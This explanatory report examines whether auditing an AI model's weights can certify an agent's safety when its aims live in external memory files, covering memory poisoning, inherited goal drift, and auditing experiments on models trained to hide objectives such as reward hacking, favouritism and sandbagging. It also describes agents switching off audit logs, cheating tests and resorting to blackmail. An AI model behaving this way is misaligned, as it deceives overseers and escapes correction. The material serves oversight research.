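# Can auditing an AI model's weights certify safety when its aims are stored in external documents?

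## Stateless models, stored documents and safety certificates

An AI agent uses a language model to work through a task over many steps, with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. Developers and government institutes examine models for dangerous tendencies, often before release, and cite the results as evidence that a system is safe to use. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads, including its starting instructions, plans it wrote earlier and notes from previous work. Some of that text can influence what the agent tries to achieve, as well as how well it does the job. Examining the model therefore covers only part of what produces the agent's behaviour, and it is unclear how far such an examination can certify safety.

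Language models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one use to the next. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes a model as something that takes text in, puts text out and has no memory between calls. A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they determine how it responds to any given input. Anything else that affects its behaviour has to reach it through its context, which is all the text available to it when it acts, including instructions, the task and anything read from storage.

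### One job in two sessions

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and an engineer asks an agent to find the fault and repair it. The agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The harness sends the model a context. The model answers with text, some of which is a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. (Some engineers keep the word "harness" for this loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The broad sense, everything in the agent except the model, is also common.)

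A session is one run of an agent, starting from a fresh context. In the first session, the model opens the shop's program files, starts a test copy of the shop and reproduces the fault, which appears when a customer presses the payment button again before the bank has replied. This work fills up the context, which has a limited length. When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces it with a summary so that the agent can keep working, a step called compaction. One page replaces a hundred pages of code and error messages, and the model no longer has whatever the summary left out.

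By evening the agent has found the cause but has not changed the program. It then saves a notes file listing the cause, three repairs still to make and the command that starts the test shop. After that the session ends and the agent loses its context.

The next morning the engineer starts a second session and asks the agent to carry on. The model's weights have not changed. Its context contains the standing instructions and the new request, but nothing from the previous day's investigation. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The model reads the notes file and begins the first repair. Because the first session did not change the program, only the notes file carries information from that session to the second.

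This is close to recommended practice. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a pattern in which Claude writes a progress log and a checklist in the first session before any substantive work, reads them at the start of each later session, and updates the log before every session ends. The tool gives Claude an external memory store, a directory of files that it can create, edit and delete, and can read again in later sessions. Switching the tool on also adds an instruction to look in the directory before doing anything else, with the warning that "your context window might be reset at any moment".

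An external document is any text outside the weights that outlasts a session and that a later session may read. A memory store is one example. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' memory, names the plain-text files that coding agents rely on in production: CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex and SOUL.md for OpenClaw. Users curate these files, and the agents can also write to them. A tutorial from Harvard Agentic Science advises users to put the instructions that every new Claude should inherit into CLAUDE.md. Logs are also external documents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" differently, to mean the stored record of everything that happened in a run, which a restarted harness can fetch to resume from the last event.

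Suppose the shop agent's notes contain one extra line. In one version it reads "Ask the engineer before changing the live shop", and in another it reads "Change the live shop directly, approval takes too long". The weights, the standing instructions and the morning's request are the same in both cases, yet the second session may ask for permission in one and go ahead without it in the other. A line like this can influence what the agent does, as well as record progress. Some models would read the second version and ask the engineer anyway, depending on their weights. So the note can account for the whole difference between two runs, but the weights determine whether such a note can make any difference. Most of the disagreement about what to audit comes from giving one of these facts more importance than the other.

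How much of a job passes through stored text is partly a design choice. An engineer at Anthropic found that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish its work early as it neared what it believed was its context limit. Compaction alone did not fix this, so the harness cleared the context entirely and started a fresh agent with a handoff file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran the whole build as one continuous session with compaction. The same job might therefore depend on a handoff document under one harness but not another, and nobody could tell which from the weights.

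### Notation

Let $w$ stand for the weights, $x$ for the context and $m$ for the memory, meaning the content of all the external documents that a session can read. The model's behaviour is a probability distribution over outputs $a$, given the context:

$$a \sim \pi_w(a \mid x), \qquad x \text{ includes } m.$$

The context can include all of $m$ if it is a short notes file, but if the store is large, the harness or the model retrieves only part of it, and $x$ includes only that part. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, uses separate symbols for the store and for what an agent retrieves from it at a given step. The distinction matters for safety because a dangerous line has no effect if no session retrieves it.

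Each session also changes the memory. Let $m_k$ be the memory at the start of session $k$, and let $e_k$ be everything else that enters that session: the instructions, the user's requests, the results of tools. Then

$$m_{k+1} = F_w(m_k, e_k),$$

where $F_w$ stands for whatever the agent writes, edits and deletes in the course of the session. (Outputs are partly random, so strictly $F_w$ gives a distribution over possible memories.) In the shop example $m_1$ is empty, $m_2$ is the notes file, and the memory after the second session is

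$$m_3 = F_w(F_w(m_1, e_1), e_2).$$

The same weights $w$ are used at every step. This is a reason to audit them, since $w$ governs both how the agent reads its notes and what notes it tends to write. But the result also depends on $e_1$ and $e_2$, which come from customers, files and web pages that no auditor has seen.

Surveys of the field describe memory similarly. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states that memory affects behaviour through what the agent retrieves, not through weight updates. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar pair of equations, one for the action and one for the memory update, and points out that they form a loop in which one bad write can pollute the store for many later steps. Its action equation represents the agent's active goals separately from the memory, but in practice nothing keeps goals out of a notes file.

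This description simplifies in two ways. First, it leaves out other writers of $m$: users edit the files, other agents may share them, and an attacker may insert text. Memory can also change while no task is running. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores and curates the memories. Second, it assumes that $w$ stays fixed. This holds for agents that remember through text, but an agent that remembers through further training would change its weights, so an audit of the old ones would be out of date.

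### What a certificate could claim

A model audit examines a model for unwanted aims or behaviour by testing what it does or inspecting its internal workings. The audit applies to the weights $w$, and the auditor chooses which contexts to run the model on.

A safety certificate is a claim that a model or system is safe under specified conditions, together with the evidence for that claim. The term is used for at least three different claims.

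The most modest claim is that the model is safe on the contexts tested, meaning that with weights $w$ it behaves acceptably on every context $x$ in the auditor's test set $T$. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a test as a task with defined inputs and success criteria, and recommends running each one several times because outputs vary. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. Statistics can extend the claim slightly beyond $T$. If an auditor draws 1,000 contexts at random from some population and sees no failure, the failure rate in that population is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That is compatible with about 30 failures in 10,000 sessions. The bound also doesn't apply to a different population of contexts, and sessions that begin with months of accumulated notes may well be one.

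A far stronger claim is that the model is safe on every context it could receive. This would make the documents almost irrelevant to the certificate, since any $m$ reaches the model only as part of some $x$. They could still matter because a series of individually acceptable steps might add up to harm. Testing every context is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), there are $10^{500}$ possible contexts of just 100 tokens. An auditor would need an argument about how the model works internally, or a reason to think that the tested contexts include the worst ones. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and cites recent incidents in which they did not, one of them during the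 institute's own testing.

The remaining claim is that a system, the model together with its documents, is safe in a named deployment. For the shop, such a certificate would name the weights, the harness, the initial notes file, the people and programs that may write to it, the tools the agent can use and the period covered. It would certify that the agent behaves acceptably in every session of that period, with each $m_k$ arising from the one before. This is narrower than the claim about every context, because it has to cover only the memories that could arise in this shop under these rules. But it requires more than an audit of $w$. Someone also has to know the rules, check that they hold and perhaps read the notes. If the shop gives the agent a new tool or lets a second agent share the file, the certificate no longer describes the system in use.

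These claims are easy to confuse. A developer may report that "the agent" passed its tests, but as Anthropic's guide to evaluations explains, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. If the harness started every test with an empty memory directory, the result holds for $m_1$, and extending it to $m_{50}$ requires a further argument.

### Why the question arises

An auditor examines $w$ once, or once per release, but $m$ keeps changing for as long as people use the agent. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, warned that stateless models that acquire memories will accumulate new beliefs and habits, which may shift their effective alignment, meaning the fit between what they pursue and what people intend. In one of Herd's examples, an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and stores the conclusion. Its values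 of being helpful and harmless to people are worded as before, but it now applies them quite differently. This was mostly a forecast when Herd wrote in April 2025, and Herd knew of no agent with long-term memory of the relevant kind.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how safely agents behave as their memories grow. In one example, an assistant writes a script to check the health of a service and saves a note on the procedure. When a user asks for the check in a later session, the assistant finds its note, follows it and exposes credentials, although nobody has attacked it. The researchers gave a fixed set of requests to agents with longer and longer memories and found that violations became more frequent. They conclude that an agent's safety changes over time and that no single snapshot can capture it. Their rates apply to the requests they chose,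 and they warn against treating these rates as the frequency of such failures in ordinary use.

Splitting oversight between organisations makes certification harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) distinguishes auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Different organisations may be responsible for each. For example, with Anthropic's memory tool, Anthropic has the weights, while the customer's own software stores the files and carries out every read and write. Text from the files passes through Anthropic's service whenever the model reads it, but customers can arrange for the company to keep none of it after the response. The organisation best placed to audit $w$ may therefore have no lasting record of $m$, which is held by a customer who usually cannot inspect $w$.

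There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on the weights. A note does nothing until a model reads it, and a model that reliably declined to act on harmful notes would protect every customer, including those who never look at their files. But the documents are specific and, for now, readable. Taylor notes that current systems store memories in text, which helps oversight, and that future ones might use formats people cannot read. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for treating persistent memory as a separate safety boundary, with explicit controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion, though it acknowledges that existing findings do not establish how widespread memory failures are in deployed systems.

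Suppose an auditor finishes auditing $w$ in January and the shop's agent has run 200 sessions by June. The agent now acts on $m_{201}$, a text that did not exist in January and that the auditor has never read. People can disagree about what the January result still certifies, whether someone at the shop has to check the notes as they pile up, and which of the two jobs should get more of a limited safety budget.

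## When a document holds an aim and when it records only progress

By June the shop's notes file might run to several hundred lines, most of them irrelevant to an auditor. A list of files the agent has already repaired is harmless, but a line that gives the agent a new aim might matter a great deal. Anyone deciding how much of the file to check therefore has to distinguish aims from records of progress, which is often hard to do from the wording alone.

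An aim is whatever steers behaviour towards an outcome as circumstances change. Task state records what an agent has done and found, but does not itself specify what to pursue.

The phrase "across changing circumstances" separates an aim from a fixed routine. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state that shapes behaviour must be able to bring about an outcome through different behaviours to count as representing that outcome. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, and the intention explains why they end up with the ingredient each time. Ward calls a state with only one effect, such as a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract, a trigger. Ward also requires that small changes in the state produce matching changes in the outcome, which excludes things that help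 with everything, such as the brain states that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball. Ward is writing about minds and brains, but the criterion works fairly well for notes. The line with the command that starts the test shop is not an aim, because it helps with every repair.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under "intention", describes an older test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. When either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper corrects the basket.

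*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of what agents keep outside the model, groups partial plans with open files and checkpoints because all of them change quickly and go stale. Other stored text is designed to hold aims. Agents tend to choose steps that make sense locally but drift from the overall objective, and *From Storage to Experience* presents explicit written goals as a remedy.

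### Four notes

The note **"Tests 1 to 40 pass"** is close to pure task state. If test 17 starts failing, the agent should correct the note. A false note could do damage by leading the agent to skip a broken part of the program, but the agent would still be trying to do the same job. An agent could instead treat the record as a target, by rewriting test 17 so that it passes again and the note stays true. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) makes the general point with Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory.

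A shop is moving its customer records to a new database, and a note tells its AI agent to "finish the migration by Friday." The note holds an aim and leaves the method open. If the copying program is too slow, the agent can split the work or ask for a faster machine. If the records haven't moved by Friday, the way to fix the mismatch is to move them, not to edit the note.

Suppose a shop's file contains the note "Customers who get refunds rate us higher." The note only describes customers, and it may well be true. Anyone who searched the file for commands would miss it. As Millikan explains, a purely descriptive representation has no use until it combines with a goal. An agent told to raise the shop's ratings could supply that goal and start refunding customers who have no right to a refund, while an agent whose only job is to repair the payment page would probably do nothing with the note.

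Some sentences describe and direct at once, such as a parent telling a child, "We don't eat peas with our fingers." Millikan calls these "pushmi-pullyu representations". A line in a notes file such as "We refund unhappy customers straight away" could work the same way. It looks like a description of shop policy, but a later session might simply conform to it.

**"Switch off the audit log before each release."** The audit log records who changed what in the live shop, and a release publishes a new version of its software. This is the most alarming of the four notes, yet it may not hold an aim. If the agent runs one command and carries on when it fails, the note is a trigger in Ward's sense. If the command no longer exists and the agent instead deletes the log entries after the release, it is pursuing an aim, which is to leave no trace of releases. The note also gives no reason. An engineer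 may have approved it because the log slowed releases down, or the agent may have written it in an earlier session to hide something. A reviewer should flag the line in any of these cases, so searching only for aims would be too narrow.

### Swapping the model and swapping the document

Because the same sentence can do different work in different agents, experiment is a better guide than grammar. Let $Y(w, m)$ be the outcome that an agent with weights $w$ and memory $m$ pursues, with everything else fixed. There are two comparisons to make:

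$$\text{model swap: } Y(w, m) \text{ against } Y(w', m), \qquad \text{document swap: } Y(w, m) \text{ against } Y(w, m').$$

The model swap keeps the document and changes the model, and the document swap does the reverse. Each test needs many runs, and the tester should block the agent's easiest route in some of them. Otherwise the test shows only what the agent did, which may not distinguish an aim from a trigger.

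Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran experiments close to both swaps, though they varied the text already in the model's context rather than a stored notes file. Their agents managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation urged them to cut emissions. The simulation made the two goals incompatible. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted towards cutting emissions. The researchers then gave its record to other models, which ran the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, though neither had drifted when it ran the fund from the start. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximising profit, so which goal a model pursued from the same record depended on its weights.

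In a test that resembles a document swap, each model ran the fund for 15 steps with the profit goal. The researchers then changed the goal in the standing instructions to minimising emissions and left the rest of the record alone. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. For some models, then, changing the sentence that states the goal has little effect when the rest of the text reflects a different goal.

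This is a problem for the definition of task state, since a log of past actions doesn't state what to pursue. An earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), went further and replaced an agent's past messages with random strings. Agents drifted more as the number of these examples grew, apparently because they copied the pattern of earlier replies. A record can therefore redirect an agent even if every line is accurate. It is safer to use "task state" to describe what a note contains than to predict how the note will affect an agent.

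Swap results also depend on which alternatives the tester picks. If every model on the market obeys the audit-log note, swapping models won't change the outcome. The weights still matter in that case, because the outcome depends on a disposition to obey such notes that all of these models share.

### A case where both matter

Suppose the shop also uses an agent to answer customers' emails and instructs it to keep ratings high and follow the refund policy. The shop tests two models, A and B, with and without the refund note, and counts how many ineligible claims each pays. The figures are invented.

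| | Without the refund note | With the refund note |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 3% |
| Model B | 2% | 40% |

An audit that starts with an empty memory would find no difference between the models. A document swap finds an effect of 1 percentage point with model A and 38 with model B. A model swap finds nothing without the note and 37 points with it. The extra effect of the combination is

$$(40 - 2) - (3 - 2) = 37 \text{ points},$$

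and neither the model nor the note produces it alone. Removing the note would prevent nearly all of the improper refunds, and so would replacing model B with model A. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the fault lies in the document.

It also matters who wrote the note. If a customer planted it, deleting it and stopping customers from writing to the file might be enough. But model B may have written it after noticing a pattern in the ratings. The shop could delete the note, run ten more sessions and see whether it comes back. If it does, the weights are leading the model to recreate it, and a single document swap will have understated their role.

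An agent may also read a note without using it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how personal assistants use their memories, gives the example of an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

### Herd's argument about new beliefs

The refund note is a small instance of what Herd warned about. Herd reasons that new beliefs change an agent's picture of the world, which governs how it pursues its goals. Most new beliefs, such as which folder the reports go in, only make the agent better at what it was already doing, but a few change what it treats as important. Herd compares this with a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian, or who finds out that lying gets results.

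There are two different mechanisms here. As a rough picture, imagine that an agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a, b)\, U(o),$$

where $b$ is what it believes, $P$ is how likely it thinks each outcome $o$ is, and $U$ is how much it values that outcome. (Language models don't literally calculate this.) The refund note changes $P$, because refunds now look like a way to get good ratings. The redefinition of "people" in Herd's example changes how $U$ applies, because different outcomes now count as helping people.

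One can partly test for the difference by showing the email agent good evidence that refunds have no effect on ratings. If it gave refunds only to raise ratings, it should stop. If it continues, it has come to pursue refunds for their own sake, or at least gives them out of habit. Menon and colleagues tested something similar by telling agents to cut emissions for a while as a means to an end, and then to return to profit. In the hardest version, models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had run a long emissions phase and failed to switch back properly. Most recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently switched back fully within ten steps.

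Herd would like to prevent agents from learning beliefs that shift their alignment, but thinks these are hard to separate from the beliefs that make agents useful. The refund note supports this, because a shop would want its agent to notice such things, and a well-behaved agent might use the note to suggest a more generous policy to the manager. Deleting every such finding would remove much of the benefit of having a memory.

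The weights still matter under this argument. In a comment on the original post, Herd noted that a learning agent still has a language model at its core, so aligning that model is still important. A wider concept of "people" changes an agent's behavior only if the agent already cares about people, and in Herd's example that concern comes from training.

### Plans as commitments

A note such as "Finish the migration by Friday" affects later sessions more by settling a question in advance than by informing them. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account of how plans do this. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) starts from the fact that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A plan helps by posing problems for later reasoning, as when someone who plans to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to get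 to the airport. It also rules out options, so a traveller who plans to meet a friend in the afternoon can't take the limousine that leaves then. Finally, it resists reconsideration, since a plan that its owner reopened every hour would be useless.

Bratman accepts that it can be reasonable to act on a plan one would have dropped on reflection, because reflection takes time and effort. If theatre tickets are slightly more expensive than expected, for example, it may be best just to buy them.

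*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a design for artificial agents. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override reopens a plan when something important enough turns up. Suppose the migration agent discovers on Thursday that 2% of customer records lose their addresses when copied. Waiting until Monday would avoid the damage but conflict with the plan. The agent will never consider the delay if the override is too insensitive, and it will reopen the deadline over every slow file if the override is too sensitive.

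A notes file often records a decision without the reasons for it. Bratman's travellers mostly avoid this problem because they remember why they made their plans and can compare what they expected with what they find. With only the file to go on, an agent in the next session can't tell whether Friday is a legal deadline or somebody's guess, so it has a poor basis for deciding when to abandon that deadline. Writing "by Friday, because the old database licence ends on Saturday" would help both the agent and anyone who reviews the file.

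Bratman and colleagues' design also separates plans, which an agent has adopted, from recipes that it merely knows. A recipe is a kind of belief about which actions would achieve which effects. A document can contain either. The migration note doesn't commit anyone to anything until a session adopts it, and whether one does depends on the weights and the standing instructions as well as on the note.

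### Otto's notebook and the coupling objection

This leaves the question of whether a note that steers an agent is part of the agent or only something that affects it. Philosophers have argued over the human version since Clark and Chalmers proposed in *The extended mind* (1998) that some beliefs lie partly outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook where he writes down what he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

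Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto. His notebook mistakenly lists 51st Street, so he walks there. Since nothing inside the two men differs, Clark and Chalmers locate the difference between their beliefs in the notebooks.

Clark and Chalmers count what is written in Otto's notebook among his beliefs only because of how he uses it. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he endorses it automatically when he reads it, and it is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They regard the last condition as debatable and leave open what Otto believes if somebody has tampered with the notebook.

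Agents' documents meet these conditions to different degrees. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory, explains that the harness loads rule files such as AGENTS.md in full before the agent starts work. This makes them even more dependable than Otto's notebook. A line deep in a large store is much less reliably available, because it reaches the context only if a similarity search finds it. Automatic endorsement depends on the model. In the hedge fund experiments, Qwen3-235B went along with the record it inherited, but GPT-5.1 did not. A line that an attacker planted fails the condition of past endorsement, though it may steer the agent just as well as one the agent wrote.

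Otto's case does not quite match the question about aims, because his wish to see the exhibition is in his head and the notebook supplies only the address. The example therefore fits the refund note much better than the migration note. Clark and Chalmers mention extended desire only in a parenthesis, about a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals. Still, they argue that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and the same reasoning seems to apply to text that plays the role of a desire.

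Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the whole approach. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that it is a mistake to conclude that X is part of Y because X interacts closely with Y. Nerve cells make muscles contract but are not part of the muscles. By the same reasoning, Otto's notebook could guide everything he does without being part of his mind.

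They think a process is cognitive because of its own nature. They propose that cognition involves content that does not derive from social convention, whereas written words get their meaning from such convention. They also argue, on empirical grounds, that brains process information differently from the tools people use. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what counts as cognitive. Clark and Chalmers had already answered part of this in 1998 by arguing that an opponent who relies only on one memory being inside the head and the other outside is assuming the point at issue. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defended the extended mind against both objections, and the dispute continues.

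The demand for non-derived content is hard to apply to language models. A notes file clearly fails it, but the internal states of a model trained on human text may fail it too, and then the criterion can't settle which part of the agent holds the aim. The point about coupling doesn't depend on a theory of mind. Perhaps the agent forms an aim each time it reads the migration note, and between sessions there is only text. The weights would then supply something general, like "carry on with what the notes set out", and the file would fill in the details. Clark and Chalmers considered a similar description of Otto, in which he believes only that the museum is at the address in his notebook, and rejected it as needlessly complicated. It may still be useful to an auditor, because it separates what an audit of the weights can examine from what it can't.

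### What the dispute changes for oversight

The dispute changes very little about the daily work of checking documents. If a note leads the agent to switch off the audit log, the effect is the same whether the note was part of the agent's mind or merely an input. Adams and Aizawa would have as much reason as Clark and Chalmers to delete the note and find out who wrote it.

Whether a note is part of the agent or only a cause of its behavior affects what an auditor can claim. Suppose an auditor tests the shop's model with an empty memory directory and sees no attempt to hide anything, and the audit-log note appears a month later. If the note is only a cause, "we found no aim of concealment in the model" can still be accurate. But if the agent consists of the model and its documents together, "we found no aim of concealment in the agent" went beyond the evidence, because the auditor had examined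 only one part of it. A report could avoid the problem by stating how the model tends to act under a given condition, for instance that it complied in 12 of 200 runs when its notes told it to switch off the log. Both sides of the philosophical dispute could accept that statement, and it is more useful to the shop than either of the others.

A similar problem arises when an auditor does find bad behavior. If an agent with six months of notes behaves deceptively, the auditor should run the document swap before blaming the weights. Otherwise a developer might retrain a model to fix a problem caused by one customer's text file. And if the auditor blames the file without checking whether the model would write the offending line again, the problem may return within a week.

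In the abstract of a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model. If that is right, one set of weights can underlie thousands of entities whose quasi-desires differ because their memories do. An audit of the weights could still establish a good deal about what these entities have in common, but it could not establish the quasi-desires of the shop's agent unless the auditor also read the shop's notes.

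## What an audit of the model can establish

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to hide bad behaviour to measure how often auditors find it. One of these models subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Its standing instructions identify it as PRISM-4 from Nexus Research (both invented) and don't include the preference. If a ministry used this model to draft briefings, an official could read every instruction, plan and note in the system without finding the aim. It exists only in the weights, so somebody would have to examine the model to find it.

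A developer could produce an aim like this by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists several ways. Training can reward a bad habit directly, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or it can reward a narrow habit that then spreads to other situations. A model can also pick up bad behaviour from the text it first learns from, and later training may fail to remove it. Anthropic believes this is why Claude agents have resorted to blackmail. Training examples that each look harmless may teach something harmful in combination, and a model might hide a bad aim throughout training by producing good-looking answers. None of these routes has to leave a trace in the documents the finished agent reads.

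### Testing what the model does

In a behavioural test, the auditor chooses a context $x$, runs the model on it several times and grades the outputs, often using another model. A bad output shows that these weights can produce that behaviour in that context. Good outputs support the weaker conclusion that failures are probably rare in contexts like the ones tested.

An auditing agent is a language model that automates the search for contexts that produce bad behaviour. It writes the tests, reads the replies and decides what to try next. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, expands each short seed instruction into a conversation of many turns with the model under test. It then scores the transcripts for how concerning and how bizarre they are, so people can read the worst ones first. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic's auditing agent could also give the model real tools on isolated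 computers. Some of the coding sessions included copies of Anthropic's internal code and started from real user sessions.

Auditors have other ways to get a model to reveal something it has learned to hide. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. These methods all rely on the fact that training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as an assistant, so the secret may come out when it writes as somebody else.

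Another model in AuditBench gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who only chats with it will rarely discover this. But when prompted to write user messages, the model wrote messages from fictional users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditing agent to compare how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

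### Reading the model's internals

In these "black-box" methods, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way from context to output. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ when the model reads context $x$.

A probe is a simple detector that an auditor fits to activations. The auditor collects contexts of two known kinds, for example some in which the model lies and some in which it tells the truth, and looks for a direction $v$ and a constant $b$ such that the score

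$$s(x) = v \cdot h_\ell(x) + b$$

is high for the lies and low for the truths. A high score in a new context then suggests that the model is lying there too. The main danger is that the two sets of examples also differ in some other way, such as topic, and the probe has learned that difference instead.

A probe can only look for something the auditor has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and describes any set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

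$$h_\ell(x) \approx b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i(x) = 0.$$

Researchers try to interpret each direction, called a "feature", by looking at the text that activates it. The auditor gets a list of concepts that seem to be active, such as AI governance or criticism of governments. The list may help the auditor decide what to investigate, but it doesn't show what the model is doing with those concepts.

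The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns them into a prediction of the next token. If this early prediction differs sharply from the final one, the model may have represented something that it did not write. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain English, though its answers can be wrong, like any other model's.

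In steering, an auditor changes a model's activations and observes the effect. Sheshadri and colleagues computed an "honesty" direction by subtracting the activations for dishonest replies from those for honest ones, and added it at layer 40 while the model wrote. Steering tests cause and effect more directly than reading activations does, but models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to being misaligned, and the auditing agent wasted time on false leads.

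### How often auditors find a planted aim

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, describes a blind auditing game. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the training process without doing what the developers want, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. This is good evidence that a skilled team can uncover a concealed aim, though one model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. Anthropic says this is the only one of its major exercises in which it worked extensively to make the planted trait hard to discover.

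In December 2025 AISI published the results of another game, which tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The results were less encouraging, because black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. AuditBench replaces the people with an auditing agent. Its 56 models are all versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 documents describing made-up evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

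The models confessed too readily at first, so the researchers built an automated attacker to extract confessions and trained the models to resist it, again in two ways. One method trained them to imitate cleaned-up answers. The other, KTO, also penalised the original confessions and made the models more secretive.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. They ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. These are some of the overall results:

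| What the auditing agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, used unaided | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing varied inputs | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

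White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools on every type of model. On the easiest type, which had learned its behaviour from documents and its secrecy by imitation, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained with KTO, the agent did slightly worse with them than without them.

The results behind these averages varied widely by type of model. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest type. On the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

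Often the agent had the evidence and did not use it well. When it had to write its own inputs for the text-completion tool, it never tried the tool in two thirds of its investigations. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. When the agent investigated this model, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

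These rates may be too high or too low for a real audit. The agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a model without one. The researchers also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent with more time would probably do better.

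The detection rate largely determines what a clean audit is worth. Suppose an auditor starts with a probability $p$ that a model has a hidden aim, the audit finds such aims with probability $d$, and it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

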